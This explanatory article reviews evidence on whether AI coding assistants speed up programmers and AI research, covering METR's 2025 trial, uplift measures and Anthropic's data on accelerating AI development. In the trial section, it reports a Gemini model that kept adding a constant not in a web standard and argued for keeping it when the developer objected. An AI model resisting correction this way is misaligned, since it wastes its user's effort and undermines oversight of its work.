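# Does AI speed up software and AI research work? The conflicting evidence and why readers disagree

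## What is being measured, and why the measures differ

AI coding assistants use large language models to help people write software. They range from tools that complete the line a programmer is typing to tools that can work for days on a written request. Since 2025, researchers and companies have tried to measure how much these assistants speed up programmers, and their results vary widely. In one randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a poll at an AI company, the median respondent reported four times the output. The tools and people differed, but so did the quantities measured, since the trial measured time taken and the poll asked about output. Much of the public argument treats the two as the same.

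The question matters outside the software industry because AI laboratories build their models largely by writing and running code. If AI speeds up the people who build AI, the next models arrive sooner and may speed those people up again. At the extreme, an AI system would design and develop its own successor, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic wrote that nobody had reached that point and that it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Progress does not speed up as much as the researchers do, because laboratories also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that researchers could therefore be working more than twice as fast while their laboratory's overall progress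 is less than twice as fast.

### From finishing lines to working for days

Code completion is older than language models. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) starts its history with Microsoft's IntelliSense in 1997, which offered to finish names the programmer had already defined. Early studies found that such tools mainly saved programmers from looking things up in the documentation. Language models could also propose new code. Given the first line of a function called "add two numbers", they would supply the line that adds them. GitHub, the website where much of the world's code is stored, used this ability in its Copilot assistant, which it previewed in June 2021, opened to everyone in June 2022 and sold to businesses from January 2023.

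Chat tools came next. Programmers described a problem to ChatGPT or Claude and copied the answer into their editor. GitHub made a chat window for Copilot generally available in December 2023. With these tools, programmers still ran and fixed the code themselves.

A coding agent takes over those steps too. It edits files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again, with little human input. An early one, Cognition AI's Devin, appeared in March 2024. According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), it solved about 14% of SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, up from a previous best unaided score of about 2%. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a limited preview in February 2025 and widely that May. In its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic advertised that the agent completed tasks in a single pass that would take a person 45 minutes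 or more. *Agentic Much?* (2026) traced adoption across 26,883 GitHub projects and found that adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, in mid-May and at the start of 2026.

METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes people. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. METR updated its figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the result as about one human work week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures count human working time, and an agent may finish the same work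 much faster. Agents can also run for a long time themselves. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents worked largely on its own for eleven days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) divides this history into three generations: inline suggestions from 2021 to 2023, then chat, then agents from 2025. When placing a study in a generation, the dates of its data matter more than its publication date. Raymond and Dillon's paper is from November 2026, but its data end in June 2025 and cover Copilot's completion and chat. The trial that found the 19% slowdown, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), falls between the chat and agent generations. Its developers worked between February and June 2025, mostly in Cursor, an editor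 that offered both chat and an early agent mode.

### How programmers' work becomes a number

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Work usually starts from a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which many projects call an issue. The programmer changes some files and saves the changes in one or more batches, called commits. When the work looks finished, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add these commits to the project. A colleague reviews it by reading and testing the code, and may ask for corrections. In companies, as Raymond and Dillon describe, the change must also pass automated tests and security scans. Someone then merges it, which makes it part of the product.

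Every stage leaves a record, so commits, merged pull requests and lines of code are easy to count, but these counts can also rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues give the two standard ways this happens: AI may write longer code that does the same job, and programmers may split the same work into more pull requests. The first appears in their own trial. Kwa compared the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per pull request when AI was allowed. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though the work took longer with AI.

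Measuring how long a task takes doesn't show whether the task was worth doing, and this becomes a serious problem once AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

### Trials, intervals and percentages

Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't confuses the tool's effect with differences between the people, since keen or skilled programmers may adopt it first. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning access to AI by chance. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time can be attributed to AI. Because the developers listed the tasks before the flip, AI could not change which tasks the researchers counted. The trial measures the effect of *allowing*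 AI, since developers were free not to use it even when it was allowed.

Chance can still affect the result, since a few hard tasks may end up in one group. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect on the logarithm of completion time, added and subtracted 1.96 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), and converted both ends back into percentages. If a trial found that tasks took 10% less time, with a standard error of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, the interval would run from 26% less time to 9% more. Because that interval includes zero, researchers could not rule out that AI had no effect or even slowed people down a little. Kwa's range for lines of code is also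 a 95% interval. It lies entirely above 1, so the extra length is probably real, though its size is known only to within a factor of two.

Studies report results as either time changes or speedups. A time change is the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens a task. A speedup is the time without AI divided by the time with it. A task that takes 20% less time with AI takes 0.8 times as long, so dividing 1 by 0.8 gives a speedup of 1.25.

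| Time change | Time with AI ÷ time without | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% shorter | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% shorter | 0.50 | 2x |
| 80% shorter | 0.20 | 5x |
| 90% shorter | 0.10 | 10x |

The time saved on a task can't exceed 100%, but speedups have no upper limit, so going from 80% to 90% time saved doubles the speedup, from 5x to 10x. Everyday phrases like "fifty per cent faster" are also ambiguous. This can mean that a task takes half the time, which is a 2x speedup, or that 50% more work gets done per hour, which is 1.5x. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that their own use of "speedup" for a percentage of time is a mild abuse of language.

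An average time ratio can't be converted into an average speedup without the underlying data. If AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another that used to take just as long, the average time ratio is 1.25, which reads as a 25% slowdown. The average speedup is also 1.25x, which reads as a 25% gain in speed.

### Three measures of uplift

All of this assumes a fixed list of tasks. Once AI makes some work faster, people change which tasks they do, so there is no longer a single list to time. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three quantities. "Old tasks" are what a person would do on a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are what the same person does once AI is available, including tasks done without it.

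Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the old list takes without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new list. Uplift in value is how much more the whole day's work is worth after the person has rearranged the day.

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

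The old list of four documents and four pull requests took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 33% (8/6 ≈ 1.33). The new list of four documents and eight pull requests takes eight hours and would have taken twelve before, an uplift of 50% (12/8 = 1.5). Measuring the value of the day's work requires a rule for combining documents and pull requests. METR uses the square root of their product, so a surplus of one is worth little without the other. By this rule, the day's value has risen from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or by 41%.

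The gap widens when AI helps more unevenly. Suppose a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Under the same rule, the engineer still splits the eight-hour day in half, producing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request before AI, and four of each with it. The work from the day before AI now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, and the work from the day with AI would have taken 24 hours before. Value rises from √3.2 ≈ 1.79 to 4.

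| | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast | +67% | +124% | +200% |

So three careful people could look at the same engineer using the same tool and report 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x, all correctly. The order is no accident:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first example shows why. With AI, the old list takes six hours, so the engineer could do a third more of everything in the usual eight. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, that plan raises value by 33%, and the engineer will choose a different plan only if it is worth more. Value can therefore rise by at least 33%. The upper limit comes from the same reasoning in reverse. Before AI, the new list would have taken twelve hours, so two-thirds of it would have fitted into the old day. The engineer chose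 four and four instead, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. The new day can therefore be worth at most one and a half times the old one.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that people have a fixed amount of time and spend it in the best way available, that AI reduces the time some tasks take and increases it for none, and that doing α times as much of everything is worth α times as much. The result is an old one from the economics of inflation. The statistician A. A. Konüs showed that the true rise in the cost of living lies between a figure based on what people used to buy and one based on what they buy now.

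Where value falls between the two limits depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. If every pull request needs exactly one document, the engineer with the halved coding time can produce 5.33 of each, and value rises by only 33%, the same as in the old-task measure. If the two are interchangeable, the engineer does best to drop documents and write sixteen pull requests, which doubles the value.

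Outside a worked example, the ordering depends on assumptions about value and behaviour. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* (2026), a newsletter on AI economics, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value; the economists agreed that they had simplified but replied that the main point survives under broader assumptions. Their reply has some support, since Cunningham and Whitfill also derive the ordering for a case in which value does not scale neatly, by comparing differences instead of ratios. The assumptions about behaviour look weaker. People divide their time according to the speedup they think they get, and the developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. People may also be spending time learning a tool or, as Kwa suggests, writing more code because it has become fun. METR accepts that such factors could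 reverse the ordering in practice.

Most people who ask about productivity want to know about value, which is the hardest of the three to observe. People asked how much faster AI makes them probably think of their current work, so their answers measure uplift on new tasks. METR (2026) suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys do this. A trial with a task list fixed in advance comes closer to measuring uplift on old tasks, but it doesn't fully do so, because developers who drew up lists in 2025 already knew what AI could do. METR places its own trials between the two measures.

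### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

New-task uplift is most misleading for work that nobody would have done before AI. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, uses himself as an example. Suppose he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review the literature on some question, and the same review would have taken him eight hours by hand. That is roughly a hundredfold speedup, and by this measure he now fits sixteen hours of work into an eight-hour day. But he wasn't spending eight hours a day on literature reviews before, so if he was choosing sensibly, the review was worth less to him than eight hours of other work. It is presumably worth more than five minutes, since he does it now. The new-task measure counts the review as the full eight hours.

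He compares this to a carmaker cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while leaving other prices alone. Many people would then buy a Cadillac, but few of them would gain as much as the old difference in price. METR's staff call such work "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill show that with enough of these tasks, new-task uplift can exceed the true gain by any factor.

METR's survey report gives the hypothetical example of researchers who build an interactive dashboard for their data, which would once have taken far longer but still isn't very important to the project. Kwa lists real examples from METR: a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for watching long agent runs, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors started building personal apps with Claude Code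 once a new model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also made apps easier to build, but he hadn't bothered, which Cunningham and Whitfill take as evidence that the apps were never worth much to him.

These are a few anecdotes from one organisation, and nobody there has measured what share of AI-assisted work is of this kind. Cunningham and Whitfill "suspect" that such work is common, and that it partly explains why people feel two to ten times as productive while economic growth stays modest. Windfall Trust suggests that it may explain the gap better than measurement error or slow adoption does, but the anecdotes are not enough evidence to rank the explanations.

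Work can be valuable even if nobody did it before. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so counting the result as four years of work overstates its value, but the reduction in errors is still worth much more than a dashboard.

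## Three readings of the same evidence

People who follow this evidence closely fall into roughly three camps. Some think AI saves programmers little time, or only appears to save them time. Others accept that individual programmers have become much faster, but think that the need for code review, human judgement and scarce computing power prevents most of that gain from speeding up the overall work. A third group thinks AI is already speeding up AI research itself. The camps overlap, and several prominent people switched between them during 2026.

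### The gains are small, or mostly felt

In September 2025, the software developer Mike Judge published the best-known version of the sceptical case, *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025). He was an early adopter of AI and had guessed that it made him about 25% faster. Then he read METR's trial, in which developers estimated a 20% gain when AI had actually slowed them down. His guess was close to theirs, so he had little reason to trust it. He timed his own work with and without AI and was a median of 21% slower with it. The result was not statistically significant, and he estimated that he would need another four months of records to tell whether AI sped him up or slowed him down, although a doubling of speed would already have shown up.

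Judge then checked whether more software was being released. He reasoned that if AI had made so many developers so productive, there should have been much more new software, including "shovelware", cheap products churned out in bulk. His charts of new releases were "flat at best", and he concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

That inference holds only if the tools were already good in the months Judge's charts covered, and if little stands between writing software and releasing it. In *I've got your shovelware right here*, the programmer Justin Searls (2025) objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when Searls thinks the tools became useful. By February 2026 the missing surge seemed to be arriving. Walker, in *The shovelware cometh*, a note on Jerod Santo's post of the same name, called the new rise "quite a hockey stick" and attributed the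 delay to the time people need to learn the tools. Judge's second assumption is even weaker. If testing and review hold up finished code, releases can stay flat while programmers get much faster, so his charts can't distinguish small gains from larger ones held up before release.

Sceptics in 2026 have mostly made narrower claims. In April, Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that a follow-up by METR had found an 18% productivity boost. He pointed out that METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. He is right that the 18% is unreliable, because it is an estimate for only ten returning developers and its confidence interval includes zero. But the METR team, whose earlier trial is the one sceptics cite most, no longer thinks that trial's result describes current tools.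 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, wrote that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the raw numbers probably understated the gain.

Some doubts concern quality and understanding more than speed. Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, describes an engineer who went back to writing most code by hand, believing this is the only way to understand it properly. Newport hears similar things from many others in the industry and thinks that handing all coding to AI "isn't currently sustainable". These are anecdotes, and they are compatible with large short-term gains followed by later problems.

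In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) give another reason to distrust enthusiastic reports, this time from company leaders. They describe how the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, while a data scientist on one of its teams reported "very limited gains in productivity". To explain the gap, they cite Aaron Levie, himself a chief executive, who says bosses can build a quick prototype with AI but don't see the 90% of the work that turns it into a finished product.

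### Individuals are faster, but the rest of the work holds them back

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has a large effect on coding itself. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it and take responsibility for it. In their view, AI has shrunk the middle layer to almost nothing and left the outer two largely unchanged. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which AI agents raised the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

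An enormous increase in code and a modest increase in finished software can both be real, because coding takes up only part of developers' time. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a 2019 review of earlier studies, which found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, the same work would take between 91% and 39% of the time it used to, a speedup of 1.1x to 2.6x. Instant coding would give a 30% gain to someone who had spent 23% of the day on it. That share is within the review's range, but releases vary in size and worth, so the match proves little.

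Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find a similar pattern in companies. The two Harvard economists studied work records from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully pass through to software output. With coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers more often sent the code back for changes. Chen and Stratton's model accounts for reviewers' limited hours and also lets AI change the quality of the work they receive. A faster programmer can therefore create extra work for a colleague, so adding reviewers may not fully solve the problem.

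Even people who build the tools describe such bottlenecks. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* recounts a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. She said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now did.

Saved time can also be lost before it reaches any bottleneck. *Frontier Radar #2*, an analysis by the German AI news site The Decoder, describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. People who used the AI tool spent about two hours a week less on email, but the researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks. The Decoder adds that employees have good reason to keep quiet about time they save, since admitting that a five-hour task now takes three invites more work. Managers have the opposite incentive because they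 have budgets to justify. The Decoder concludes that the gains are strong on single tasks but muted for whole companies.

Computing power also limits progress in AI laboratories. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had raised researchers' labour productivity by about 1.6x. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2x.

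### AI research itself is already speeding up

Favaro and Clark made the opposing case for Anthropic in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. They cited company records showing that, by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. They conceded that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. They also cited the company's poll, in which the median answer was four times the output, but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the tasks people do only because AI makes them easy.

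Favaro and Clark accept that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this may matter most. But they think breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. So even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, they argue, each researcher can direct far more work than before, and the gains compound.

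This reasoning has a weakness, which the essay partly reveals. Favaro and Clark write that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. Automating the labour does not give the laboratory more chips. They also expect human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. They agree on both points with people who stress bottlenecks, and differ mainly in expecting these limits to be overcome. The company is also describing its own product, using records that outsiders cannot fully check.

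Kwa, at METR, reached a related conclusion from outside Anthropic, using only the eightfold figure. He reasons that researchers divide their time between code and other work according to what helps most. If their other work strictly limited how much code they could use, they would have shifted time away from coding long before producing eight times as much. He infers that coding agents alone probably more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. The inference fails if AI code is padded or barely useful, or if people write it for fun. Kwa considers each of these partly true but thinks the effects would have to be very large to bring the figure below 2x. He notes that others at METR disagree.

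Todd was more doubtful in the spring. Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Todd considered four explanations. Anthropic might have been catching up after a lag, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power that it could not keep increasing at that rate. Models might have been picking up general skills that made long tasks easier. Or AI might have made researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast, which would be the start of a feedback loop. Todd rejected the last explanation, because a 1.2x gain in overall progress falls far short of threefold, and found the first two most plausible. Todd concluded that there were signs of acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

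By November there was also METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers were also confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, one of the two explanations Todd had favoured. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material could support more than one interpretation.

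The assessment changed some minds, or at least contradicted some expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made only minor updates to his views because he had made the major ones earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not present herself as part of the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She had been revising upwards all year. Early in 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts from that January already felt "much too conservative". Todd had also moved on from "too early to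 tell". In a November post quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

### Disagreements that are really about dates, people or quantities

Some of these accounts can both be right because they describe different periods. Judge wrote about 2025, with charts that mostly ended that spring. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the important change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and describes giving up hand-written code around then after almost four decades of programming. Anthropic's assessments of its own progress also come from different dates. Kwa quotes the company's statement of April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, while Mowshowitz reports that by the autumn its estimate was at least 1.5x.

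The people studied also differ in their experience with AI tools. Most developers in the 2025 trial were new to the editor they used. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison suggested that the trial's result mainly reflected a learning curve. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience with the editor, who did work faster with AI. One developer is weak evidence, but experience matters when comparing these developers with Anthropic's staff, who use the newest models every day and sometimes before release.

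A 30% increase in releases across GitHub, a 2.5x gain for a researcher and a doubled pace of model improvement measure different things, so all three could be true.

Some disagreements remain after all this sorting. For Anthropic's researchers in the first half of 2026, the staff's median answer was 4x, Kwa's central estimate was 2.5x and Greenblatt's was 1.6x. The definitions differ slightly, and Kwa counts only help with coding, but all three are estimates of much the same thing at one company within a few months, so at most one can be close.

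The other lasting dispute is about the work that people still do. Favaro and Clark suspect that "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. They cite a test in which Claude's suggested next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time, though Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher took a detour. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to move on to harder decisions, because once AI can make a given choice well, every competitor can use it and the advantage comes from the choices AI can't yet make well. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, but Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even if such tools became reliable, societies could still use law and custom to make a person answer for the result. That is partly a claim about what people will allow, so measurements of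 productivity cannot settle it.

### Where the readings part

Five narrower questions are open to evidence, and the camps answer them differently.

- Can anyone still compare work with AI to work without it? The sceptics' best evidence is a randomised trial from early 2025, and it ages quickly if developers will no longer work without the tools. Kwa treats their refusal as a sign that the gains are large. People may also refuse because working with AI is more pleasant.
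- Do self-reports tell us anything? Judge stopped trusting his own estimate after reading the trial. Favaro and Clark treat such estimates as too high but still informative, which works only if the exaggeration is small compared with the gain.
- What do counts of code show? Kwa thinks they reveal how researchers value their time. Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI-written share of code has almost nothing to do with whether a company needs fewer engineers.
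- Do individual gains reach the firm? Chen and Stratton find that they do so only in part. It is less clear whether the rest is lost for good or merely delayed until companies reorganise how they review and release software.
- Are AI laboratories progressing faster, and is AI the cause? METR's answer to both is a tentative yes for Anthropic. Its estimate falls from about 2x to 1.4x when it includes models from other laboratories, so the answer for the industry may be different.

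## The 2025 trial that found experienced developers slower

The trial that sceptics cite most often had only sixteen participants. In early 2025, METR paid these developers $150 an hour to work through their own to-do lists, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI.

Earlier experiments had mostly given programmers artificial exercises. In one well-known experiment, people built a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues thought this exercise was unlike most programming and suspected it favoured the AI, which had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other studies had looked at real work but measured it by counting commits or lines of code. METR wanted to time real tasks, chosen by developers who did not yet know whether they could use AI.

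### How the trial worked

METR looked for developers who knew one large project very well. Fifty-one filled in a first survey, METR shortlisted about twenty, and the results cover sixteen. On average, those sixteen had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were open source, meaning that anyone can read the code and propose changes. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell.

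Each developer listed fixes and improvements they wanted to make anyway, splitting larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. METR flipped its simulated coin only after they had made these forecasts.

On tasks where METR barred AI, developers could use search engines but not generative AI, including code completion that relied on a language model. On the other tasks they could use any tool they liked, or none. METR paid for Cursor Pro subscriptions and held a half-hour call to teach the developers to use its agent. They mostly ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. They finished most of the tasks in February and March.

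Developers did the tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished change for review, then reported how long they had worked before submitting it and how long they had spent on corrections afterwards, excluding time spent waiting for the reviewer. Because the corrections counted, developers could not easily save time by submitting worse code.

METR paid developers the same hourly rate with and without AI, so any incentive to work slowly would have applied to both conditions. It worried that a bonus for each finished task would tempt developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

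### From 246 tasks to 19%

The developers completed 136 tasks on which they could use AI and 110 on which they could not. On a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the coin had happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group: the developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the following equation:

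log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. The constant α sets the starting level, δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε covers everything else that made a task quick or slow. That leaves β as the effect of allowing AI on tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, a further step turns β into a percentage:

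time change = e^β − 1

The estimate of β was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had expected AI to save them time, and so had the outside experts whom METR asked to predict the result.

| | Time change from allowing AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
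| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The experts knew how the trial worked and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. METR also offered them more money the closer they came to the right answer.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the figures METR released, also found that the developers spent 24% more hours with AI. The 19% figure describes a typical proportional change, so a ten-minute task counts as much as a four-hour one. Longer tasks have more influence on the 24% figure because it measures hours. The two figures would agree if task times varied equally widely with and without AI, but the reanalysis found more variation with AI.

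The average also doesn't show how often AI helped, because no one did the same task both with and without it. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that the data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of the tasks. METR estimates that a quarter of the developers worked faster with AI.

### Where the time went

METR had people with programming experience label what the developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. After METR removed faulty recordings and a few in which developers had broken the rules, 84 hours from 74 tasks remained.

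When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They wrote prompts, waited for the AI (about 4% of their time) and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, points out that these are shares of a longer total, so developers saved less time on coding and research than the shares suggest. Prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than was saved. He suggests that waiting for the AI may also break people's concentration.

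These recordings can't explain the whole slowdown. Becker and Rush told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the recordings, partly because shorter videos were cheaper to label.

One participant, who maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, described tasks that went badly. He expected to spend half an hour finding out why some tests ran slowly, but it took him more than four hours with AI. On another task, the agent repeatedly failed to follow the conventions of neighbouring test files, so he had to check its work and rewrite his instructions. It eventually produced three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again, and he had to restart it. While he was implementing part of a web standard, a Gemini model kept adding a constant that is not in the standard, and when he objected, it generated arguments for keeping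 it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. One was how well the developers knew their projects. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each kind of task before starting, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds they knew well. It was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at working with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code.

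The size and complexity of the projects also seemed to contribute to the slowdown. One developer described the AI making strange changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. The AI also lacked information that nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depend on it, but explaining every such case in a prompt is difficult.

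The fourth factor was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and writing it by hand.

The last factor was over-optimism, which helps explain how an optional tool could slow developers down. They could have stopped using AI if they had noticed that it was making them slower, but they mostly didn't notice.

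The evidence for each factor is thin, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few in each, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. But the factors fit with their early tests of agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help on several of the same projects. The agents could often write code that did the main thing the task required, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Many of these attempts would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but a maintainer would still have to finish them. That may be why models that did so well on benchmarks saved these developers no time.

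### Why it felt faster

The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured was 39 percentage points. In a discussion of how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said it considered this gap a more reliable finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval shows why, since its lower end is close to zero but still far from the 20% saving that developers reported. METR considered using the words "Developers Overestimate Speedup" in the title of its main chart, but decided that this would underplay a slowdown it had measured, particularly one that seemed to conflict with its own earlier research on how much AI could do.

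The developers predicted reasonably well how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, so they had some idea of which tasks suited it, but they were wrong about how much it helped overall.

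Quentin Anthony, who was working on GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, was one of the four developers who got faster. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports his time saving as 38%. In an interview for Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*, he said the average result shocked him. He thinks people overestimate the gain because using AI is fun. After a long struggle with a bug, they remember enjoying the conversation that solved it and forget how long the conversation took.

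Anthony also says that AI can write documentation or simple tests in seconds, which is so satisfying that developers start giving it work it is bad at. After half an hour of failed prompts, they find it hard to give up and start again by hand. His remedy is to stop after about ten minutes. This is sensible advice, but his results can't show that it works. He completed only ten tasks in the trial, five with AI and five without, so the 38% is a very rough estimate.

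The maintainer of jsdom had a similar feeling while working more slowly. Getting the agent to write dozens of repetitive tests was like a game, and more fun than writing them himself, but he doubted that it was any quicker. Without AI, he had simply written code he knew well. Others may have judged their speed partly by how hard the work felt. Some told METR that AI made tasks take less effort, though one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which could be reasonable even for someone who knows that it takes longer.

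METR's questions may have added to the error. Developers made a separate forecast for each task, but they gave their later estimate in response to a single question about all their tasks. They had to remember weeks of work and guess how long half of it would have taken without AI.

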